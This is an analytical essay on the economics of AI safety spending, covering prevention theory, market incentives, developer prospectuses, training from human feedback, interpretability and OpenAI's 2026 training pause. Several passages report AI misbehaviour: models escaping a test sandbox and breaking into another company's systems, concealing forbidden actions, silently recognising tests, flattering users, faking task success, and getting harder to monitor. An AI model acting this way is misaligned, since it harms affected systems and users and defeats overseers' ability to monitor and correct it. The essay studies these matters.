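Peter reports that Jullien and colleagues solved the puzzle in 1999 by showing that greater risk aversion raises spending on prevention if and only if the chance of loss is below a threshold. For one simple form of *u*, Dionne and Eeckhoudt had already found that the threshold is one half. In general, the threshold depends on which people one is comparing, so it is hard to test.

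*Paying to Improve Your Chances* (McGuire, Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1991) describes the two sides of the threshold as insurance and gambling. A homeowner who puts up a lightning rod is paying for a form of insurance, because the rod reduces a small chance of something bad. More risk-averse people will pay more for that protection, but less for a gamble such as hiring an expensive photographer to increase a small chance of a modeling career.

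In the example of the $1 trillion loss, the chance of disaster is at most 10%, and the cost of safety work makes the worst outcome only 1% worse. This looks much more like the lightning rod, so a dislike of risk probably strengthens the case for spending. Someone who thought disaster almost certain and safety work unlikely to work would be closer to the model with her portfolio, and greater risk aversion could then be a reason to spend less.

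Peter also describes a more discouraging result by Sweeney and Beard, who proved that no two people can be ranked by how much they spend on prevention in general. For any two people, there is some kind of prevention on which the first would spend more and another on which the second would. The size of a company's safety budget is therefore a poor guide to how much the company fears risk. A developer may spend less than its rivals because it is reckless, or because it doubts that the available methods work well enough to be worth the money.

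### Later refinements

Dionne and Eeckhoudt's model has a single period, so people pay for prevention and learn whether it worked at the same time. AI developers often pay years in advance. Courbage and colleagues describe how this delay can reverse part of the result. When the chance of loss is one half, people averse to downside risk spend less on prevention than someone indifferent to risk if they pay and face the loss in the same period. Menegatti (2009) found that they spend more if they pay one period earlier, because they prefer to have more wealth when they are exposed to the risk, and paying early achieves that on average. *Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities* (2026) extends this model by allowing the value of money in the later period to depend on a person's health.

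Health matters because the original argument assumes that people will miss the money if the worst happens, and they may not miss it much if they die. Courbage and colleagues give a standard formula for what someone would pay to lower their risk of dying. It implies that people will pay more for the same reduction in risk if they are already likely to die, which economists call the "dead anyway" effect. In the extreme case where money is worth nothing to the dead, a person with a 50% chance of dying would pay 1.8 times as much for a small reduction as an otherwise identical person with a 10% chance. Dionne and Eeckhoudt's result is therefore a weaker reason for restraint if the disaster would kill the people paying to prevent it than if it would only bankrupt them.

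In practice, people often seem to put less into prevention than their own preferences would justify. *Insurance decisions under nonperformance risk and ambiguity* mentions an experiment by Masuda and Lee in which participants made too little effort at prevention whether the loss came early or late. In *The prevention puzzle* (2022), Han Bleichrodt attributes underprevention to prudence (another name for aversion to downside risk), loss aversion, and "likelihood insensitivity", a tendency to treat different probabilities as more alike than they are. The last seems especially relevant here, because someone who hears both 10% and 6% as "unlikely" would think the $10 billion buys nothing, although it removes two-fifths of the risk.

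### Could this argument excuse a useless programme?

Judging by the odds may seem to put safety spending beyond criticism, because an uneventful year is no evidence of a mistake and a disaster can always be one of the unlucky 6 in 100. Suppose another programme also costs $10 billion but does nothing, so the chance of disaster stays at 10%. There will still be no disaster in 90 cases out of 100, and after each of them the programme's manager can give the same defence as the manager of the programme that works.

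One year's outcome is little help in telling the two programmes apart. Suppose an observer initially thinks a programme is equally likely to be the useful one or the useless one. After one uneventful year, the probability that it is the useful one rises from 50% to 94/(94 + 90), or about 51%.

This objection is serious, but it applies to accepting the defence without checking its premise. The $10 billion was a good bet because it lowered the chance of disaster by four percentage points. The useless programme lowers it by nothing, so judged by the odds it was a mistake in all 100 cases, including the 90 uneventful ones in which someone judging only by results would have been satisfied with it. Judging by the odds therefore condemns useless programmes more often than judging by results does, provided that somebody can find out the odds.

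The programme must also lower the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point to be worth its cost on average, since $10 billion is 1% of $1 trillion. That is still not enough if the same money could have done more elsewhere. If another programme would have cut the chance from 10% to 4% for the same price, choosing the one that cut it to 6% was a mistake, even though it saved $30 billion on average after its cost.

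The developer doesn't need to be certain that the programme works. If the programme has an even chance of cutting the risk from 10% to 6% and otherwise does nothing, the expected reduction is two percentage points, which is still worth $20 billion. The programme breaks even if it has a one in four chance of working. Below that, it is a bad bet for anyone who cares only about the average outcome.

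People who dislike risk may want better odds than that. Courbage and colleagues describe work by Briys and others on protection that may fail. Such protection adds the risk of wasting money on something that doesn't work, and they found that this can lead a more risk-averse person to spend less on loss reduction. A fire makes it clear when sprinklers have failed, but a disaster wouldn't show that a prevention programme had failed, because it might have happened even if the programme had lowered the chance to 6%.

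The developer therefore has to show that its spending lowers the risk, and a year in which nothing happened doesn't show that. It needs evidence gathered before any accident, such as how often a filter stops testers who are trying to get past it. The developer also has an interest in the answer, since the people who estimate how much a safety programme reduces the risk often have budgets that depend on the estimate.

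## The case that safety work pays even when no disaster threatens

It is hard to estimate how much a safety programme lowers the chance of a disaster. On the third view, developers can justify much of their safety spending without that estimate, because the same work makes models more reliable in ordinary use and customers pay for reliability.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between safety work and building models that appeal to companies, because "businesses value trust and reliability". He has an obvious interest in believing this, but an economic model gives some reason to think he is partly right.

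### How customers come to pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one AI provider that sells access to a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot saves an agency money but sometimes gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. The agency can train the model further on its own data or pay the provider for a safer one.

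The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. Each firm then bargains with the provider over a fee, decides how much to add to the provider's safety training, and competes with the other firms for customers. In the main version of the model, the provider pays nothing when a chatbot makes a mistake. It invests in safety only because it can charge the firms more for a safer AI model.

A firm's cost of producing one unit, such as one booking, is

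*c* = *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β.

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and the rest is the extra cost of accidents. The firm's own safety data is *k* and the provider's is *n*, both measured in units where the model's original safety equals one. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data helps less with travel bookings than an agency's own data would. The exponent β measures how quickly accidents fall as data accumulates. If β is 1, doubling the total in brackets halves the cost of accidents.

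Let *A* be the profit a firm loses when its unit cost rises by one, and λ the price of a unit of its own safety data. The firm chooses *k* to make *A* × *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β + λ*k* as small as possible. It therefore keeps adding data until the next unit saves exactly what it costs, which happens when the total reaches

*k*ₘ = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

If the provider has already supplied that much, the firm adds nothing. Otherwise it makes up the difference.

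Competition affects the result through *A*. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can win business from its rivals, and it counts that business as a gain even though its rivals lose it. If there are ten firms, β is 1, and their products are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm buys twice as much safety as would maximise the whole industry's profits. In the terms used for armies, some of this is contest spending, but unlike an extra gun, it also makes the chatbot less likely to give bad advice.

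Tsoy also compares the firms' choice with the level of safety that maximises "market welfare", which is the industry's profits plus consumers' benefit from the products. In the same example, the firms buy about 3% more safety than this level, though with only five firms they would buy slightly less than it. But market welfare does not directly include the harm that accidents do to consumers, so even firms that exceed this level may buy too little safety for society as a whole.

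Each additional firm reduces the others' profits, and with them the amount each wants to spend on safety, so more competition does not always make AI safer.

### Why the provider may still do too little

The provider's work benefits every customer at once, so the provider has more reason to invest when it has more customers. But it has to bargain for its reward and receives only part of what the customers gain.

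Suppose ten firms each want a safety level of 8, ρ is one half, and a unit of data costs 1 for everyone. Suppose also that they pay a subscription and that bargaining gives the provider half of any gain. The table follows from Tsoy's formulas.

| Provider's level (*n*) | Provider spends | Each firm spends | Everyone together spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extra work) | 0 | 7 | 70 |
| 6.25 (most profitable for the provider) | 5.25 | 5.5 | 60.25 |
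| 25 (cheapest for everyone together) | 24 | 3 | 54 |

Going from 6.25 to 25 would cost the provider 18.75 and save its customers 25. The provider would get back only half of that saving in higher fees, so it stops at 6.25. The chatbots are equally safe in all three rows because the firms make up whatever the provider leaves undone. But the industry loses money, since ten firms pay separately for work the provider could have done once. The chatbots become safer only if the provider invests so much that its customers add nothing, which can happen when it has enough of them.

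A rule requiring the provider to reach 25 would therefore save the industry 6.25 in this example. Tsoy finds that a moderate requirement always helps when customers still pay for their own safety work, but one that is too strict can drive the provider out of the market.

These results apply to ordinary mistakes. Tsoy assumes that accidents increase with use of the model and that their rate falls smoothly as safety data accumulates, and states that the analysis "does not account for catastrophic risks posed by the models". A travel agency whose chatbot answers a million questions a year can count its mistakes before and after the extra training. This is still prevention, but with a million chances for a mistake each year, the benefit shows up even in a year without a disaster.

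The model also assumes that more safety investment never makes the AI less useful, which is doubtful for filters against misuse. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. Anthropic promised that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often.

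Customers would welcome the drop in false alarms whether Anthropic had made its filters more accurate or just less strict. They notice when a filter blocks an honest question, but they are unlikely to notice when it lets through someone else's dangerous one. The market therefore rewards a developer for reducing false alarms, which is real safety engineering, but it can also reward it for weakening its safeguards.

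### What Anthropic told its investors

In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock-market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in which it had to warn investors about anything that might hurt the business. On the cover, the company presents its legal form as part of its commitment to safety. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

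Anthropic uses its mission to appeal to investors. Will Douglas Heaven of *MIT Technology Review* quotes a passage in which the company invites them to see its shares as a chance to join something larger than a transaction. His essay appeared in Chinese translation as 观察者网's *Anthropic，以“救世主”为名粉饰万亿野心* (2026). Heaven argues that Anthropic portrays its technology as mysterious and dangerous and itself as the only company fit to handle it, and that investors naturally want to be part of that story. If he is right, safety has a commercial value that Tsoy's model leaves out. That value would be less reassuring, because an investor can't easily tell a reputation for safety from actual safety, whereas an agency can count its chatbot's mistakes.

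Anthropic postponed the first stage of training a new model for over a month while it strengthened its protection against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company warned that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth. The delay is hard to classify as a safety measure or a commercial one, because a stolen model could be dangerous and would also be a commercial loss.

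Anthropic has also lost business because of its refusals. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, recounts that the company would not let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic is fighting the designation in court and has warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, adds that the company expects its public positions on safety to attract further hostility, perhaps including investigations and worse treatment in government contracts, but plans to keep speaking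 out.

None of this shows that safety is bad for business overall. A company lists dangers in this part of a prospectus partly to protect itself from lawsuits, so the benefits are unlikely to appear there. Investors were not put off, since the shares opened 34% above the $83 offer price in November. But they were also buying into very fast growth, so we can't tell from the price how much they valued the safety work.

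In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic was trying to look like a normal company in its IPO filing. He argues that it played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he concludes that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing presents harms only as possible costs to Anthropic and includes little about how its products could harm everyone else.

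*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, as saying that the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The dispute with the Pentagon looks like such a case, and Anthropic has so far accepted the cost. A company that acted safely only because safety pays would have had much less reason to accept it.

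### From alignment research to a product

Training from human feedback is probably the best example of alignment research that turned out to be profitable. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to teach a machine a goal that nobody knew how to write as a formula. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. A program called a reward model learned to predict the answers, and the robot learned to move in ways that the reward model scored highly. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

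The reward model gives each clip a score *r*. It predicts that a person will prefer clip A to clip B with probability

*e*^*r*(A) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that the person will choose A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match people's choices as closely as possible.

In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the method to make language models follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, an earlier model, even though the new model had only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it later that year. Other developers adopted the method, and some have since replaced much of the human feedback with feedback from AI models. Tsoy lists the method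 among the techniques that can make a model less toxic and less willing to give unqualified advice or help with misconduct.

The people who did this research could learn whether their work was useful without waiting for a catastrophe, because customers could feel the difference in every conversation. But the method teaches a model to produce what people approve of, which isn't always what is good for them. In an early experiment, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. High ratings are weak evidence that a model is safe, because a flattering model may well please its customers.

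### Reading what a model does not write down

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, took longer to become useful. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations, that mean nothing to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The pair scores better when the rebuilt numbers are closer to the originals, so the first copy has to put information into the description that the second can use.

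The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by other methods. They examined Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which it believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. This matters for safety because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

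In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted from trying to explain a model completely to work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that improving and deploying monitors that inspect a model's activations directly has become more urgent, because models may come to do more of their thinking without writing it down. The team also uses interpretability to find out why models have misbehaved, including when they attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar turn towards practical problems a year earlier, as Smith describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

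These tools are useful even in a year without a catastrophe, since someone has to find out why a model broke into a system it should have left alone. That doesn't mean they bring in revenue. Lindsey justifies the change of direction by the needs of safety work and doesn't mention sales. The change is also risky, because teams that concentrate on results within 18 months may neglect research that would take ten years. Some of the most important precautions against a catastrophe could take that long.

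### Would developers do profitable safety work anyway?

The obvious objection is that if reliability helps sell AI products, any competent company would pay for it without a safety budget. The commercial benefits of safety work would then justify only spending that companies would have made anyway, much as tax relief does nothing for employment when it goes to firms that were already going to expand.

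Tsoy's results partly answer this. The provider in the table did some safety work for profit but stopped at 6.25, when 25 would have minimized the total cost to everyone. Safety work can pay off for the developer or for the developer and its customers combined, and the market reliably encourages only work that pays off for the developer.

The objection is stronger for precautions against rare catastrophes. Suppose a developer spends 100 on safety: 60 on reliability, which brings in 110, and 40 on precautions that matter only in a disaster and bring in nothing in an ordinary year. The company makes a profit of 10 on the whole budget and could announce that safety pays for itself, but it would make 50 without the precautions. Only the odds and size of a disaster can justify spending the 40, and most of the losses from a disaster would fall on outsiders. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors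 that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Profitable safety work can still make precautions against catastrophe cheaper. Suppose a monitoring system that catches only catastrophic behaviour would cost 40 to build from nothing. If the company already runs monitors for everyday faults, extending them might cost only 10. The company would then have to justify spending 10 rather than 40 on prevention, so a much smaller reduction in risk would be enough. The overlap depends on the work. A monitor for everyday faults could perhaps also catch a model sabotaging research, but making a booking chatbot reliable doesn't make the model behind it harder to steal.

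### When safety work makes models more capable

Some critics think that profitable safety work can do more harm than good, because making a model more attractive to customers also brings more money and effort into building stronger ones. Training from human feedback helped make ChatGPT a success, and that success intensified the race between developers. Christiano has defended the research, arguing in part that others would soon have developed something similar. This is a reasonable defense, but if others would have developed the method anyway, the safety researchers who did so early also deserve less credit for its benefits.

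Developers may also present ordinary progress as progress on safety. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" and proposed a way to detect it. They combined many models' results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, and found that results on many safety tests closely followed it. For example, more capable models generally did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, so a developer could improve its score on this test without doing any safety work. More capable models did worse on other tests, such as one that measures knowledge useful for making weapons.

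Those models are long out of date. A correlation also doesn't make a test worthless, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better whatever the cause. But the method identifies the properties on which safety spending is most likely to make a difference, namely those that don't improve by themselves as models become more capable.

More recent evidence suggests that models are becoming harder to monitor. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic likewise warned in its prospectus that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they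 are "may decline as a result". Improving the product will not solve this problem, so somebody has to fund work on it.

Successful safety work can still raise the total risk if it leads people to use AI more. Suppose a company gives a model ten dangerous tasks a year, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident. Better alignment cuts that chance to 0.5%, and the company responds by giving the model thirty such tasks a year. The expected number of serious accidents rises from 0.1 to 0.15 a year.

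Safety work may already be benefiting developers in this way. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the core of the business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Alignment work that makes the models trustworthy enough for this job is useful immediately, and it also brings the next, more capable model closer.

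## What developers spend on safety, and what is left when the money is gone

Frontier developers don't seem to publish complete safety budgets. They have published a few percentages, mostly shares of compute, and each is a percentage of something different.

### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026, days after Dario Amodei called on the leading developers to slow down together, his company, Anthropic, released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It covers how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute from 13 to 20 July. AI-driven research used about 12%.

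Anthropic reports compute partly because outsiders can check it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An inspector can count chips and the hours they ran, but would find it much harder to measure how much of a researcher's week went to safety.

The estimate covers only one week, so a large training run that week would have made safety's share look small. It also covers only research and development, so it presumably leaves out the filters that check customers' conversations for misuse. The 6% and the 12% may overlap, since AI agents can do safety research too.

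The share of compute a developer reports spending on safety depends heavily on what it counts as safety and which total it divides by. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips run and let an auditor check the totals. Their example is an imaginary company that uses 64% of its compute on research that makes models more capable, 4% on other research, and 4% on classifiers that look for misuse. Nearly all the rest serves customers or sits idle. If the other research is all safety work, this company could truthfully report that safety takes 4% of its compute, 6% of its research compute, or, with the classifiers included, 8% of its compute.

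Any figure for safety spending also depends on which research counts as safety. Larsen and Dean put a job under capabilities if it makes models any more capable, even if it also makes them safer, so training from human feedback would probably go there. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err toward classifying research as capabilities, because a company whose capabilities research was limited would have a reason to relabel it as safety. They admit that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification. A company that counts everything with some safety benefit will report a larger safety share than a strict auditor would for the same work.

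Even a small share of a developer's compute can cost a lot of money. Mowshowitz gathers from Anthropic's prospectus that the company has compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. One percent of those commitments is about $8 billion. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus on one such contract, under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, although either side can end it on 90 days' notice. If half of that compute went to research, and 6% of that half to safety, the safety work would cost $450 million a year on this contract alone.

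The same amount can look large next to a different part of the budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Only about $500 million went on the final training runs that produced released models, and the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. If OpenAI had used 6% of its research compute for safety that year, that would have been $300 million, or 60% of its spending on the final runs.

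### OpenAI's 2023 pledge

OpenAI once promised a much larger share. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured to date to this effort.

The promise was smaller than it sounds because the words "to date" fixed the amount at a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in 2023, which would become a smaller share as the company bought more. If OpenAI's total had tripled every year, that amount would have been about 7% of the total after one year, 2% after two and less than 1% after three.

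Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved their team and moved its other members elsewhere. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. People familiar with its work told Fortune that month that OpenAI had never provided the promised 20% of compute and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. If they were right, much of that compute never went to safety, so it can't count as wasted safety spending.

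### Two weeks in August 2026

OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 is a clearer case of a developer giving something up for safety, mostly time. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes the two events that led to the pause. In July, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment for the test, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The test results for Astra, which had no part in the break-in, came on 7 August.

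On 18 August OpenAI gave details of the slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, with no restart date, while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and the models' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety.

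Right after the break-in, OpenAI also paused the use of frontier models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in mid-August that many jobs involving Astra or cyber research were still waiting for tougher security. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure.

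Anthropic's figures suggest that the company would pay nearly $600 million for unused compute if the chips under its SpaceX contract stood idle for two weeks. But a pause in one kind of training needn't leave chips idle, because the company can use them for other work.

Lost sales could cost more. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. At that rate, revenue grows about 5.9% in two weeks. If a delay had put the company two weeks behind on its whole growth path, it would have lost about 5.6% of the quarter's revenue, or more than $900 million. A short pause in training would probably cost much less, because customers can keep paying for the models already on sale.

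Anthropic judged the need for a pause differently that August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require one. But Anthropic has put off training for another reason, delaying it for over a month to protect its models from theft.

OpenAI has since released Astra. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranked a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI evidently remained competitive despite the pause, although no one can say whether it would have been first without the pause.

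### The 20% that OpenAI does pay

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring in August, a continuing expense. Simple classifiers inspect a model's internal activity every time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning they can read. For the most serious alerts, the system calls in staff from the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the model's work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

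OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors, meaning the compute used to run models rather than adjust them. If the monitored work took up 30% of a company's compute, the monitoring would add 6% to the company's total. The monitoring does not fulfil the 2023 pledge, which was for research. Constantin reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the extra compute.

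### Counting papers

Publications give another rough measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers that Google DeepMind has listed since 2023. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety. The share of safety work rose at OpenAI and apparently rose slightly at DeepMind, but showed a "very robust downwards trend" at Anthropic.

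This surprised the author, because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety. One possible explanation is that the company's product teams have started to publish more. If a company publishes 5 safety posts out of 10, and later 8 out of 32, its safety output has grown by 60% while its safety share has fallen from a half to a quarter.

The count also gives a short blog post the same weight as a paper that took a year. The author thinks DeepMind's list of papers is probably a better guide to how its researchers spend their time than a company blog is. But safety researchers at DeepMind had told the author that getting resources or permission to publish was becoming harder, and the count omits any paper that a company holds back.

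Comparable spending figures for DeepMind, Meta and xAI are hard to find. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies with the help of an independent panel, but the grades are judgements of how well a company handles safety, which may not match how much it spends.

### Why the percentages don't compare

Suppose a developer employs 1,000 researchers at $1 million each per year and spends $4 billion a year on research compute. It assigns 150 researchers and 6% of the compute to safety. It publishes 50 papers, 20 of them on safety.

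| Measure | All research | Safety | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,000 people | 150 people | 15% |
| Compute | $4 billion | $240 million | 6% |
| Staff and compute together | $5 billion | $390 million | 7.8% |
| Papers | 50 | 20 | 40% |

All four shares describe the same company in the same year. The compute share is lower than the staff share because this developer's safety researchers use less compute than their colleagues. Some real safety research also uses little compute. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety project from April 2026 in which nine AI agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. The project used about $18,000 of compute, so a company could run a great many like it with little effect on its compute share.

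The share of papers is high because the developer has more reason to keep its other research secret. The evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Safety papers are less likely to help rivals in this way, so companies can publish them more freely.

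None of these measures includes delay, and a delay can distort them. If Anthropic halved its other research and left its safety research unchanged, safety's share of research compute would rise from 6% to about 11%, even though Anthropic would be doing no more safety research than before.

### What is left afterwards

A percentage also doesn't measure what a company still has after spending the money. What remains varies a good deal, and so does the value of the spending if the feared event was never going to happen.

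| What the developer pays for | What is left | Value if there was no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Records and detection software | Whatever ordinary faults it caught |
| Testing | Information about one model | Sometimes large, if it allowed a release |
| Delay | The work people did in the meantime | Only the other uses of that work |
| Research | Methods, tools and knowledge | Only its other uses |

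Monitoring uses compute for as long as it runs, and yesterday's monitoring does not protect a system today. If nothing was ever going to go wrong, the developer is left with only the logs and perhaps some unrelated problems that the monitoring happened to find. The logs are useful because they record how often the alarms went off and how many were false. That can help the developer make monitoring cheaper or decide that some jobs don't need it.

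Running costs are also easy to stop. A developer that has overestimated the danger can cut its monitoring next month and lose only what it has already spent. OpenAI allowed some paused research to resume under new controls, and without the monitoring it might have left that work paused. An extra 20% for monitoring may be much cheaper than not doing the research at all. The research might turn out to have been safe anyway, but the company had to decide without knowing that.

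Testing leaves a developer with information, which is valuable only if it could change a decision. Suppose that releasing a model gains 10 if the model is harmless and loses 200 if it is dangerous, and that a perfect test can tell which it is. If the chance of danger is 2%, releasing the model untested is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 5.8 on average, so a developer that cares about the average would release it. If the chance is 5%, the average is −0.5, so the developer would hold the model back and get nothing. With the test, the developer can release the model if it is harmless and hold it back if it is dangerous.

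| Chance of danger | Decision without a test | Average result without a test | Average result with a test | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Release | 5.8 | 9.8 | 4 |
| 5% | Hold back | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

In the first row, the test is valuable only because it stops a release in the 2% of cases where the model is dangerous. In the other 98%, the developer spends the money and the test changes nothing. In the second row, all of the test's value comes from the 95% of cases where the model is harmless, because without the test the developer would have held back a good product. A developer worried enough to withhold a model can therefore gain from testing it when the model turns out to be harmless.

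Real tests are less conclusive. After testing Astra, OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model was critically dangerous, but hadn't established that it was. The results still changed what the company did. If OpenAI had intended to carry on regardless of the results, even well-run tests would have been worth much less. Test results also go out of date quickly, because a good result for one model is only weak evidence about a more capable successor.

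A developer that waits two weeks and then continues as before has only postponed the danger, unless others used the time to prepare. OpenAI used its pause to strengthen its research systems, test them with attacks, and extend its monitoring. Some of that work will probably stay useful even if Astra would never have harmed anyone. For example, OpenAI cut the riskier jobs off from the internet more thoroughly and reduced the standing access that people and programs had to its systems, and both measures also help against human intruders.

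But OpenAI could perhaps have done the same work without pausing. The pause was useful only if training during that work would have been dangerous, or if engineers needed the systems to be idle while they changed them. A company that learns it was too cautious can cut its monitoring budget, but it can't recover the time it lost to a pause.

Research tends to leave the most behind, but research aimed at a danger that was never going to arise may never help anyone unless it has other uses, as training from human feedback did. Research still has an advantage over monitoring, because any number of developers can use a published method, whereas monitoring OpenAI's models doesn't make Google's safer. Research that its own developer turns out not to need may therefore help a competitor whose models have the problem it addresses.

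### How fast safety knowledge goes out of date

Some of what safety researchers learn applies only to the model they studied. Developers usually have to retrain a classifier that reads one model's internal activity before using it on the next, because the same numbers no longer represent the same things. Knowing how to monitor a model through its written reasoning becomes less useful as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. General methods can last much longer. Developers still use training from human feedback almost a decade after the backflip experiment, although they have changed it a great deal.

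METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR warned that much of its evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain.

Suppose a safety method works for four generations of models before it fails. If a new generation arrives every six months, the method lasts two years, and a research team that needs a year to find a replacement can start when the method has a year left. If a new generation arrives every three months, the method still protects four generations but lasts only one year, so the team has to start as soon as the method comes into use. At that pace, a team that needs two years would be late even if it started then.

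If a developer produces new generations of models twice as fast but keeps its safety team the same size, it does half as much safety research per generation, even if its annual safety budget hasn't changed. It can make up the difference by hiring more people or speeding up the research. In Anthropic's April project, AI agents closed 97% of a performance gap in 800 combined hours of work, while two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week.

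If results like that carry over to other safety problems, safety research might keep up without a much larger budget. But the April project had a gap that researchers could measure, and many safety problems have no such measure. AI agents also speed up the research that makes models more capable. By Anthropic's figures for July, that work and other non-safety research used more than fifteen times as much compute as safety research.

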